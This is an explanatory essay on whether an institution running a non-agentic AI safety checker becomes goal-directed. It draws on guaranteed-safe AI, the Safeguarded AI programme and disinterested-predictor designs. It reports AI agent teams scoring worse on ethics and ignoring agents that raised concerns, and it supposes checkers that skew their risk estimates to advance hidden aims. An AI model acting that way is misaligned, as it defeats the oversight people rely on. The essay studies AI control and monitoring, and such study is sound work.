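# Whether a Human Institution Operating a Non-Agentic Checker Forms a Goal-Directed System

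## The checker, the institution and the question

In AI safety research, a checker (also called a verifier or gatekeeper) is a system that takes a proposal from another system or person and returns only a verdict on it, or a probability that it will do harm. In several schemes for using powerful AI, an AI system writes a plan, a checker passes or rejects it, and rejected plans never run. Designers want the checker to be non-agentic, which means that it does not select its outputs in order to bring about some state of the world. Much of the appeal of such a checker is that it has no goal to advance by distorting its answers.

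Someone has to set up the checker, feed it plans, tune it and act on its verdicts. When the stakes are high, this operator will usually be an institution such as a regulator, a company or a public authority. People ordinarily speak of institutions as wanting things, such as more money, more staff or a wider remit. So a safety scheme that removes goals from the machine might reintroduce them through the operator. The question is whether the operator and the checker together, the combined system, have goals, whether those goals are coherent, and whether they bring with them aims such as survival and wider jurisdiction. The proposers, the people or AI systems whose plans the checker examines, are not part of the combined system.

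### From world model to verdict

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Eric Drexler had proposed a forerunner, "open agencies", in 2023. It splits consequential work among AI systems that suggest plans, others that help evaluate and select them, and others that carry them out. Drexler cautioned that the scheme describes roles, and that a system of any capability could fill any of them. A system's role as a checker therefore doesn't show that it is non-agentic, and somebody has to establish that separately.

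The guaranteed safe design starts with a world model, a formal description of how a proposal would affect the world. The model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what might happen next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right, and a cautious guarantee has to hold for all of them.

The specification is the formal statement of which effects are acceptable. Mathematically, it is a function that takes a policy (a rule for choosing actions based on past observations) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) gives the example of a cap on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have stayed unhurt had the controller done nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications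 with no upper limit because an AI system should be able to satisfy the specification completely and then have nothing further to pursue, unlike a system that tries to maximise a reward.

Then someone has to show that the plan meets the specification, which takes most of the labour. An AI system searches for a proof certificate, a piece of mathematical evidence from which the conclusion follows, and the checker confirms that the certificate is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the search to finding a needle in a haystack and the check to confirming that it is a needle, which a few hundred lines of human-written code can do. People who rely on the result need to understand that code, but they don't need to read the plan or the proof. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 rewrite of the British thesis, gives the Lyapunov function as the standard case. This quantity only falls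 as a system runs, much as friction drains the energy of a pendulum, and its existence shows that the system settles down. Finding one for a power grid controlled by a neural network may be very hard, but checking a candidate is far easier. AI can also help with the checking, provided that its shortcuts affect only how efficiently the check runs and never whether its result is correct. Dalrymple had already set this condition in an early draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under his online name, davidad.

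In the last step, the checker computes or estimates the specification's value for this policy in this world model. The plan passes if the value lies in what Dalrymple and colleagues call "some permissible set". Their definition does not specify this set. Where the value is a probability of harm, choosing the set means choosing the highest estimated probability at which a plan still passes. They also recommend monitoring a plan that passes for signs that the world model has gone wrong, and disabling the AI if such signs appear. They recommend having a backup controller ready because some systems, such as a moving car, cannot safely be left without one.

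A second design uses a forecast instead of the proof. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor, the core of their "Scientist AI", to estimate the probability that an output causes a given harm. A guardrail then withholds any output whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

No checker of either sort can be right every time if it has to handle arbitrary programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any non-trivial class of dangerous programs of the kind it defines, no algorithm can block every program in the class and nothing else. The theorem may not apply to a checker that only sees plans in one narrow format. But in practice, a cautious checker will still reject some safe plans because nobody found a certificate for them. Someone other than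 the checker must decide what to do with those plans.

### Judging and searching

The case for checkers relies heavily on the distinction between an optimiser, which searches for outputs that bring something about, and a verifier, which only judges what someone gives it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on its internal workings, not on the results it produces. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. The optimiser was the human designer, who looked through possible tools for one that would hold water.

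A proof checker looks a lot like the bottle cap. It takes one plan and one certificate and checks the certificate step by step. The comparison also calls for caution, because the bottle-cap example still involves a goal, which belongs to a person standing next to the cap.

The line between proposing and checking is also not always clear. Some of the verifiers that Dalrymple and colleagues describe search for inputs on which an AI system misbehaves, and the better ones quantify their coverage. The result of this search for flaws in a plan does not depend on what the verdict will bring about, so such a verifier can still be non-agentic. An automated planner can construct plans that both reach a goal and satisfy a safety specification, which combines proposing and checking in a single program. The full "gatekeeper" that Dalrymple planned in 2024 was also much larger than a proof checker. It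 included AI models that help write the world model, models that search for proofs, and a training loop that changes the proposing AI to make its behaviour easier to verify. Only the small component that returns verdicts is a clear case of a non-agentic checker.

### What the operator decides

A verdict depends on choices that the checker cannot make, and so does everything that happens afterwards. The operator makes these choices, or picks whoever does:

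- The world model. Dalrymple wants teams of humans to audit it, since every guarantee rests on it, and warns that in social applications even a fully transparent model has free parameters in which bias can hide.
- The specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say it should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Somebody has to convene the deliberation and write down what came of it.
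- The threshold, which their definition leaves blank.
- Which proposals the checker examines, and for how long. Some verifiers give estimates that improve the longer they run, so a plan that fails after an hour might pass after a day.
- What follows a verdict. A pass permits a plan without obliging anyone to run it. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives groups of stakeholders the final go or no-go, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approvals that expire unless the system passes again.
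- When to override. On paper, every output needs the verifier's approval. But an operator that can edit the specification or the threshold can get a rejected plan through anyway, and an emergency in which nothing passes will tempt it to.

These choices matter more as AI systems take over the search for proofs. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which are the parts people have to understand and audit.

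### A change of course at ARIA

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million over four years to the design (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). Part of the original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. ARIA (2025) then invited bids for an £18 million grant that would have paid one host organisation to do all the machine-learning work. It planned to judge bidders partly on their governance arrangements.

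ARIA never made the grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and that many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive soon without a dedicated team. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes in the May 2026 thesis that the £18 million went to modelling and verification tools instead. Ammann also judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and redirects the programme towards societal resilience. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, which include power grids, and its *Safeguarded AI* page now puts cybersecurity first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries,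 similarly made societal resilience a separate research pillar.

Checkers survive all this, since ARIA still funds tools to produce and check certificates. But a single regime that everyone agrees to use now looks less likely than a patchwork of operators, each with its own specification, threshold and source of income. Ammann lists "stewardship" among the programme's open problems, meaning whether institutions can absorb the technology without losing the channels through which people keep those institutions broadly in line with human interests. Ammann thus assumes that an institution can drift away from the people it serves, but leaves open whether such drift amounts to having a goal.

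### An invented grid authority

A power grid is a convenient test case. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion for 2022/3, so small improvements are worth a lot. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a real project to write safety specifications for AI agents that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. The authority in the following example and its figures are invented.

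Each month AI planners submit 1,000 plans for running the grid. The checker passes every plan with a certified blackout probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and 200 pass. A three-member board picks one of these to run. The authority earns a fee that rises with the chosen plan's savings.

In this example, the planners are the proposers and the authority, including its board, is the operator. The checker removes 800 plans and does not rank the rest. The board then sets aside another 199, and the fee gives it a reason to prefer whichever plan saves the most. None of this requires anyone to be corrupt or even careless, and every plan that runs has a valid certificate.

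The certificate's reliability also depends on the authority. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the invented authority's engineers put ε at 1 in 1,000 per day. Over a 30-day month, the guarantee then holds with a probability of at least about 97 per cent. That leaves up to a 3 per cent chance that it does not hold for the actual grid, some 300 times the threshold. Even if the checker makes no mistakes, the larger risk is that the model is wrong, and the authority decides how much to spend on making it accurate.

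### Four questions

Several questions about this authority are easily confused. One is whether the authority and its checker have goals at all. A system is goal-directed, in the sense used here, if the outcomes it brings about explain its behaviour, and if its behaviour changes when the route to those outcomes changes. One test is whether the board's choices would shift to keep the savings coming if gas became expensive and batteries cheap. Philosophers who believe in group agents, organised groups that themselves hold aims and act on them, may credit the authority with a goal. Others will see only three board members and some engineers using a tool.

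The goals, if there are any, may not be coherent. The board might favour savings in May and low emissions in June, by two votes to one each time, and no single ranking of plans would fit both months.

Consistent choices need not bring instrumental aims, such as survival, money or power, which are worth seeking because they help with many other aims. A public authority could pick cheap plans with perfect consistency for twenty years and then close without protest when the government winds it up.

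Does the distinction between verifier and optimiser still hold at this level? This question could be the awkward one even if the answer to the other three is no. Each month a thousand plans go in and one comes out, and a fee influences which one. How strongly this process selects for savings is a separate question from whether anyone or anything in it wants them.

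## The view that what matters is whether the checker itself has goals

One response to the worry about the operator is that it matters more whether the checker itself has goals. People have long experience of watching and restraining institutions with goals. A machine that has its own goals and predicts the world far better than people do would be new. On this view, the first priority is to make sure the checker has no goals, because an institution that uses such a checker is at worst an ordinary institution with a very good instrument.

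In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger of advanced AI comes from combining great ability with agency, and that agency arises through training. A model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its behaviour, can produce goal-seeking more directly. They propose an alternative, Scientist AI, which would learn to explain its data instead of acting on the world or pleasing people. They intend it partly as a guardrail on AI agents that others build anyway.

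The idea of a useful AI without agency predates Scientist AI. Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have introduced the term "tool AI" in 2011, compared it to Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive. Critics replied that the best plan a tool could find might be to turn the tool itself into an agent, as in the post *Tools want to become agents*. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* added that agents would outcompete tools in the market and make better predictions. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action scores best, but a tool only displays the action while an agent carries it out. Safety then depends on how people use the software. Scientist AI's safety depends instead on how developers train it, so a user who acts on every answer doesn't thereby give the predictor a goal.

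### Training a predictor with no stake

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues turned this idea into a formal argument about one component, the predictor. The argument depends on the difference between predicting what agents will do and being an agent. They call a predictor disinterested if nothing has selected its forecasts for their effects. Such a predictor can still forecast a fraudster's next move, or even the effects of publishing its own forecast. Earlier work on AI oracles, systems that only answer questions, looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train one that is very unlikely to form preferences.

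Ordinary training text mixes facts with boasts, threats and sales talk. The design starts by labelling every record as either a factual observation (a direct measurement, the output of a computation, a proven statement) or a communication act, which records who said what, where and when. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is recorded as a statement from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ in 2025. Most sources are labelled as communication acts by default. A message in which someone begs for their life is then treated as evidence about the writer, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to produce more text like it.

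The labels also matter for checking. For each record of the form "A wrote X", training must include the separate, unobserved question of whether X is true. An operator can then ask whether a plan will cause harm, and the answer may differ from what people would say about the plan. Bengio and colleagues describe what the labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They also don't want developers to start from an existing language model, except in experiments.

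The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. The designers start with a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and favours simple ones. Conditioning the prior on the data set Dₙ gives the posterior, Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). Nobody can compute this exactly, so a neural network approximates it, and the training objective reaches zero only when the network's answers match Pₙ on every query. The prior, the data and the question therefore determine the target answer. What the operator plans to do with the answer does not affect it, unless the question is about those plans. Bengio and colleagues call this honesty, though a posterior based on thin data can still be badly wrong.

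The next and most important condition is consequence-invariant training. No part of the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens when people deploy its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes, as well as subtler feedback such as saving several versions of a predictor and keeping whichever made the smallest errors after release. Later observations of the effects of deployment may still enter a larger data set for a later training run, as ordinary records.

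Mathematically, a consequence-invariant objective gives a predictor the same score before and after any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probabilities. An objective that favoured one future over an equally likely one would fail this test, because swapping the two would change the scores. In one of the paper's examples, a point on the number line steps left or right each turn, and the published forecast can shift the odds. Left and right are mirror images here, so an invariant predictor that steers the point towards +5 on one side must steer it equally strongly towards −5 on the other. It therefore can't steer the point to +5 from everywhere, but it can still steer it to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out that the protection is therefore only as good as the available symmetries. They also require the symmetry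 only in the training process, since a half-trained predictor will break it through ordinary mistakes.

This condition applies to the operator as well as the programmers. Suppose the invented grid authority trains three checkers from different random starting points, uses each for four months, and keeps the one under which savings were highest. Even if savings appear nowhere in the training code, the authority has selected a predictor for its consequences, which violates the condition. Whether a checker is disinterested therefore depends partly on how the institution chooses and replaces its checkers.

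The last step is the guardrail, which applies a threshold to the rise in predicted harm from releasing an output instead of withholding it. The rise is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so doubling a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 adds about 0.69. This assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. But the invented authority can't let the grid go a month without a plan, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis and a conservative default.

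### The bound on dangerous predictors

So far this describes the predictor that training aims at. Real training stops short of the target, and it might stop at a predictor that is nearly right in general and badly wrong about harm where it counts. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. The limit applies to the whole deployment, whereas the guardrail's threshold applies to one output at a time. Their main theorem is short:

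P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The bound groups all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the target. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Training may raise the dangerous fraction within a band, but by a factor of at most C_bad. After training, the dangerous fraction in every band is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell, and so is the average over all bands. As a made-up example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

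The proof takes only a few lines because most of the argument is in its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues assume that a finite C_bad exists. They argue, but do not prove, that C_bad is small because training provides no signal about consequences, so any drift towards dangerous predictors could only happen by accident.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users might take 100 mistaken "safe" verdicts per user. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

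That number deserves very little weight. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence, and a single network gives all 10,000 verdicts, so one misconception, such as that flattery never hurts anybody, could produce thousands of wrong verdicts together. They say in their appendix that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss. Nobody has measured R_shell, and they concede that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. A search could refute a small R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't establish that R_shell is small.

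The theorem defines danger by the posterior Pₙ, not by the real world, so both the predictor and the definition of a dangerous predictor miss any hazard that leaves no trace in the data. Bengio and colleagues must also assume that even a perfect predictor's guardrail would keep total harm within the limit, because many small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up. They offer readers who doubt C_bad a fallback argument: with enough computing power, the predictor approaches Pₙ and inherits whatever safety Pₙ has. That argument still needs the assumption about total harm, and it doesn't guarantee that a predictor is safe at any particular stage of training.

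The theorem is more useful as a list of conditions that would have to hold than as an estimate of risk. The more persuasive part of the case rests on how predictors are trained, not on the numbers. There is less reason to expect a predictor that steers the world if nothing in training favours predictors for their effects on the world than if all of it does.

### Putting the agency where people can see it

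Bengio and colleagues accept that somebody still has to act on the predictions. The predictor sits inside a scaffold, a program that selects which questions to put to it and what to release. They note that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor isn't. They would place any agency the system needs in the scaffold's code or in human processes outside it, and require explicit, audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes.

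The advantage of a goal of this kind is that people can read it in the code or in a board's minutes, argue about it and change it. A goal in a neural network may be invisible, and it could also distort the answers that people would rely on to look for it.

In one version of the invented grid authority, the checker is disinterested and the board cares only about its fee. The board runs the cheapest of the 200 plans that pass, but the other 800 stay blocked, and the risk estimate for the cheapest plan is as good as the data and the world model allow. In a second version, the board is public-spirited, but the checker has an aim of its own and skews its estimates to advance it, so the board can't tell which plans are safe. A new fee schedule might be enough to repair the first authority, while the second needs a new checker and some way of knowing that the new one is better.

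This seems a good argument for dealing with the checker first. It leaves open whether the authority with the greedy board has a goal.

Sometimes the scaffold's choices determine which future comes about. Publishing a price forecast moves the market, so several different forecasts may each come true if published. The predictor can identify them but has no basis for preferring one. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which could, for instance, release the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. The criteria they list as acceptable include accuracy, calibration, fixed tests and predicted harm, but not the operator's income. An operator could still favor a neutral-looking criterion because it raises income, and whether auditors would notice depends on their own incentives as well as the operator's.

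The guarantee covers only the danger that the predictor itself acquires a goal nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, agentic scaffolds built on top of it, deployments in which several predictors interact, and any engineering of the prior or the data that would make the posterior itself steer deployment towards harm. They write that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

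A theorem about one component can hardly cover everything that someone might attach to it, but the operator controls much of what this one excludes, including the training data and the scaffold. An institution that wanted a lenient checker could leave most of its near-misses out of the data. Even an honest, perfectly disinterested predictor might then give the institution's plans a low probability of harm.

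### The chess-move classifier

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and said that a classifier is not goal-directed. In a comment on the paper's announcement, *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, on the discussion site LessWrong, Raymond Douglas objected that one could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality. If its outputs were relabeled as moves, it would be a chess player, though nothing inside the model would have changed. If that is right, no one can determine whether they are dealing with an agent by inspecting the component.

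Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the 2025 paper who posts as mattmacdermott, answered with what amounts to a test, though he noted that the paper's arguments represent Bengio's views more than his own. He argued that a powerful agent is worrying because its outputs are whichever ones will cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. Its outputs therefore have to change if people are going to respond differently. An oracle's outputs depend on a criterion such as truth, which stays the same whatever people do next.

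The test works well on the chess case. Suppose the user will play whichever move is ranked last. A system built to win under that arrangement would reverse its ranking, but the classifier would rank the moves exactly as before, and the user would lose. So the two systems do differ, and the difference is in the component.

But Douglas has a point about the classifier paired with someone who always plays its top move. The pair will win games, and it finds another route to a win when the opponent blocks one, so it is goal-directed by the definition given earlier. Another commenter in the thread suggested that the model alone may not be an agent while "the model + the way it is used" might be. MacDermott agreed that scaffolding can turn an oracle into an agent. He denied only that acting on an oracle's answers at all makes the oracle as much of an agent as any other system.

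How far this applies to a checker depends on what people ask it. The chess player takes the top-ranked option, while a guardrail doesn't rank the outputs it lets through. If the hypothetical board stopped asking about blackouts, asked the same predictor which plan would save the most, and ran that plan every month, it would have built the same kind of system as the chess player.

Douglas and MacDermott moved closer to agreement. MacDermott described a spectrum. At one end is a system trained for years on a company's share price, which would almost certainly become a powerful agent if it became competent at all. At the other is a system whose training depends only on its outputs and never on their effects. Douglas accepted the spectrum and called the direction promising, but still thought the paper made too sharp a distinction and that its safeguards were likely to fail at superhuman levels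 of ability. Someone else in the thread raised a problem that nobody resolved. If agency helps a system learn, a non-agentic method may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power may bring back some of the agency.

### An oracle with a narrow channel

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, raises the more general objection that an oracle in a persistent world is an agent with narrow bandwidth. A checker might fit this description because its verdicts affect which plans run, the plans change the grid, and the changed grid shapes the next batch of plans. A robot is in the same kind of loop, but with a much wider channel. Even a checker that only passes or fails plans sends up to 1,000 bits a month into the world if it handles 1,000 plans a month.

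Bandwidth, however, measures how much influence a system could have, and doesn't show that anything selects its outputs for that influence. A thermometer in a public square affects what thousands of people wear, but it would give the same reading if they all ignored it. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to be like the thermometer in this respect. It can forecast the effects of its own published answers, but those effects don't feed back into its training. They also require it to be stateless, meaning it keeps no memory between queries, which makes a scheme spread over many answers harder to sustain.

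The strength of this reply depends on whether training has worked, which we can't yet determine from the bound. Statelessness is also weaker in practice than it sounds, because Bengio and colleagues allow a query's context to include earlier queries, and institutions keep files. The hypothetical grid authority would naturally attach last month's plans and verdicts to this month's questions. Together, the authority and the predictor would then have a memory, even though the predictor would still have none of its own.

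## The view that goals belong to the assembled system

Researchers who study skilled work and industrial accidents claim that people, tools and procedures form one working unit, and that nobody can tell what the unit will do by studying its parts one at a time. The idea that an authority and its predictor can have a memory together is one instance of this claim. If a memory can belong to the unit, perhaps a goal can too, and then it wouldn't help much that the checker has no goal of its own.

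### A cockpit's memory

The classic example comes from *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) by Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and trained pilot who had observed crews on more than 100 airline flights. It describes one task on a mid-sized jet, the MD-80. As an airliner slows to land, the crew must extend its flaps and slats, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing, before it drops below certain speeds, or the wing may stop producing enough lift. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew needs the right set for each landing.

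About half an hour before landing, when the pilots have little else to do, the one who isn't flying reads the plane's weight off a display and opens a booklet to the card for that weight. The card for 122,000 pounds lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with the flaps and slats retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 128 for landing. Both pilots then slide small markers, called speed bugs, to these speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Later, when the needle nears a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting and the other pilot moves the lever.

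By then neither pilot needs to have the numbers in mind, only to notice that a needle is near a marker. Hutchins therefore rejects the usual description of the speed bug as a memory aid. The pilots' memories are no better, but the cards, the bugs, the spoken call-outs and the pilots together retain the speeds and produce them at the right moment. A complete theory of human memory wouldn't explain how this works, because much of the process happens outside anybody's head.

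Nobody planned some of what the cockpit can do. On the final approach, an orange marker called a bug shows the target speed on the airspeed dial, and its base happens to cover about ten knots. A pilot can therefore tell whether the aircraft is within five knots of the target by checking whether the needle points at the bug, without subtracting. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar dial told Hutchins that the specifications didn't even set the width of the base.

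The invented grid authority could remember things in the same way. Its threshold of 1 in 10,000 would still determine which plans pass even if the engineers who chose it had left and nobody still there knew why they chose it. Mistakes can last in the same way. If a crew opens the booklet at the wrong weight, they get a complete and consistent set of wrong speeds, and the error remains unless someone compares the card with the weight display.

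But a system can remember things without having goals. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, the philosopher Ronald Giere accepts that thinking can be spread over people and instruments such as the Hubble telescope, but holds that the agency involved is still ordinary human agency. The cockpit example can't settle whether the whole system has goals of its own, because the pilots already want a safe landing. Settling that would require a case in which the system pursued something that its members did not.

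### Accidents in which the safety devices worked

The engineer Nancy Leveson has a more practical reason for studying the whole. Most safety tools are based on the assumption that accidents start with something breaking. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* proposed an alternative that includes social and organisational structures, and Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes its current form. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a management team, acts on a process to meet goals within safety limits. It relies on a model of the process, which feedback keeps up to date. Controllers form a hierarchy, with software and operators at the bottom and managers and regulators above them. An accident happens when this structure fails to keep the process within its limits, which can happen even if every part does its job.

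That is roughly what happened at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2014. Workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in a reactor and were warming it up with ethylbenzene. The two reacted, which everyone involved had believed impossible, and gave off gas. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare, as designed, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. Pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices to control, and the reactor exploded.

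The belief that no reaction could occur had once been correct. Tests had shown that the original catalyst didn't react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests, despite similar incidents at other Shell sites. Government inspectors mostly confirmed that the company had the right procedures on paper.

The protection system resembled a non-agentic checker. It responded to a set condition and had no stake in what followed. It would have passed any test that checked only whether it obeyed its rule. A checker could likewise validate every certificate correctly and still fail the invented authority if the world model still described the batteries of five years ago.

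This is a good argument for examining the whole authority, but a weaker one for saying that it has a goal. In Leveson's method, stakeholders name the losses they want to avoid, and the analyst then looks for control actions that could cause those losses. The analyst can do this without asking whether the system itself has a goal. The same is true when *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses the method to model AI governance as a hierarchy of controllers.

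Experiments with teams of AI agents come closer to the question of goals, because experimenters can put the same model to work alone and in a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on 12 tasks that set a business aim against an ethical constraint, such as raising a regional bank's profits without discriminatory lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, the groups did better at the business aim and worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from groups gave them an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics, against 0.72 for those from single agents. The transcripts suggest that the groups did worse on ethics because managers cut the work into narrow pieces, which led agents to stop considering the ethics of the whole, and because agents stopped emailing those that raised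 concerns.

The size of the effect depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings but persisted in the third. OpenAI's GPT models showed it only in some scenarios. How a system is structured can also help. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system whose verifying and evaluating agents see different information. Its verification stage correctly rejected six drafts in a row for unsupported claims.

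So the arrangement matters in either direction, but the business aim in the experiments by Shen and colleagues came from the instructions. The groups lost a constraint that had held the single agent back, rather than acquiring a new goal. Losing a constraint also seems the more likely failure for a human institution that divides its work among departments.

### Four features in separate places

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, in *Decomposing Agency*, offer a way to say where the parts of an agent are. Douglas is the critic who raised the chess-move classifier. They list four features that an effective agent needs in some form, and illustrate them with someone who wants tea:

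- Goals: I would like a cup of tea.
- Situational awareness: I know where the kettle is.
- Planning capacity: I can work out that I should go downstairs and put it on.
- Implementation capacity: I have hands and legs.

In a human being these are intertwined, but they can also be in separate components. Scaffolding, the interfaces and procedures that carry information between the components, then joins them into a system that acts.

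Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give the everyday example of a publicly traded firm. The firm as a legal entity has a goal, to maximise shareholder value, and can take formal actions such as appointing a chief executive. It can't think, so its board of directors supplies the understanding and the plans. The board, which they call a planning oracle, has a legal duty to serve the firm's goal instead of its own. If the directors do their duty, the goal that explains the firm's behaviour need not be any director's private goal. The firm is a better case for the assembled-system view than the cockpit, though it relies on people who have agreed to act on the goal.

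The invented grid authority divides up as follows.

| Feature | Where it sits | What the checker supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The fee, the board's own aims and any legal duties; the specification limits how the authority may pursue them | Nothing |
| Situational awareness | Engineers, meters and the world model | An estimate of each plan's blackout risk |
| Planning capacity | Mostly the AI planners, plus the board's choice among the 200 plans that pass | No plans, only the removal of 800 |
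| Implementation capacity | The control room, contracts and the legal power to run a plan | A veto, as far as the authority honours it |

The checker therefore provides part of one feature and, derivatively, part of another. It doesn't provide planning capacity, which Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe as a function that takes a situation and a goal and returns an action, because a checker takes an action and returns a verdict. Most of the planning happens outside the combined system, since the proposers don't belong to it.

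The remaining system can still look like an agent if the supply of plans is good. Suppose the board retires and a clerk follows a written rule to run the cheapest plan that passes. Neither the clerk nor the checker cares about savings, yet each month the authority runs the plan that saves the most. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas allow for goals like this, which exist as a text that the other components work from. They also suggest that a classifier could serve as the goal if the rest of the system looked for outcomes it would approve. The checker would serve as a goal in this way if the planners began aiming to pass it, even if the checker itself hadn't changed.

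They present all this as a map of possible designs and leave open how ideas like power-seeking apply to an agent made of several parts. Such ideas are hard to apply to the clerk's authority, for example. It reliably finds cheap plans, but nothing in it would try to keep the authority open if the government decided to close it.

### Whether the whole can have more agency than its parts

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) define functional agency as a matter of degree. A system has it if it uses information from its environment to generate actions toward an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts its behaviour to maintain or improve its performance when that relationship changes. A self-driving car has some functional agency, since it models what steering and braking do. A person has more, because people can imagine what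 would have happened otherwise and abandon a strategy that isn't working. Someone else may set the objective, because the definition concerns freedom in choosing means.

They claim that a system can have a high degree of functional agency even if its components have little. The grid authority seems to support this. The checker estimates outcomes better than anyone on the board, but it pursues no objective and makes no adjustment to keep savings up. The board has an objective and adapts, but without the checker it has only a rough idea of how a plan would affect the grid. Together they use a good model of the risks to choose plans that increase savings, and they switch plans when gas prices change.

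However, people are already at the top of Miehling and colleagues' scale on all three conditions. The researchers were mainly concerned with language-model agents, whose causal reasoning they considered weak and which might gain a lot by working together. A checker gives a board better forecasts, which makes the board more effective but not a higher kind of agent. Miehling and colleagues were also writing a position paper. They describe ways agency could emerge but don't measure any, and they say that none of them is automatic.

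One of their examples does apply to institutions. If one agent splits up a task and sets a second agent's subgoal, the pair has set a goal that no human wrote, though each agent was only choosing means. The longer the chain, the less the original instruction constrains the final step. An institution does this whenever it turns a broad purpose into targets. Suppose a minister asks the invented authority for cheap and safe power. The board turns this into a savings figure, and a manager turns that figure into a target for rejecting fewer plans. The modelling team then meets its target by choosing optimistic assumptions about storms.

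Nobody in this case wanted a riskier grid. To decide whether the authority has a goal of its own, an auditor would have to make the storm assumptions realistic again and see how the authority responded. If it found another way to let the same plans through, it would be useful to describe it as goal-directed. If rejections simply went back up, the bad result came from a bad target, and there would be no reason to speak of a goal beyond those of the people involved.

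### A person with a thermometer

The main difficulty for this view is that it counts too many things as agents. Someone who reads an outdoor thermometer before deciding what to wear has a goal, can act, and acts better with the thermometer than without it. If every useful combination is an agent, then the person and the thermometer form one agent, and adding an umbrella forms another. We would then learn nothing about the authority and its checker by calling their combination an agent.

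Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked whether a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. Markič's *Extended Cognition* reviews two standard objections. One is "cognitive bloat", the worry that the mind would then include everything its owner consults. The other is the causal-constitution fallacy, the mistake of concluding that something is part of a process because it affects the process. For example, a thermometer affects what people wear, but that alone doesn't make it part of their decision-making.

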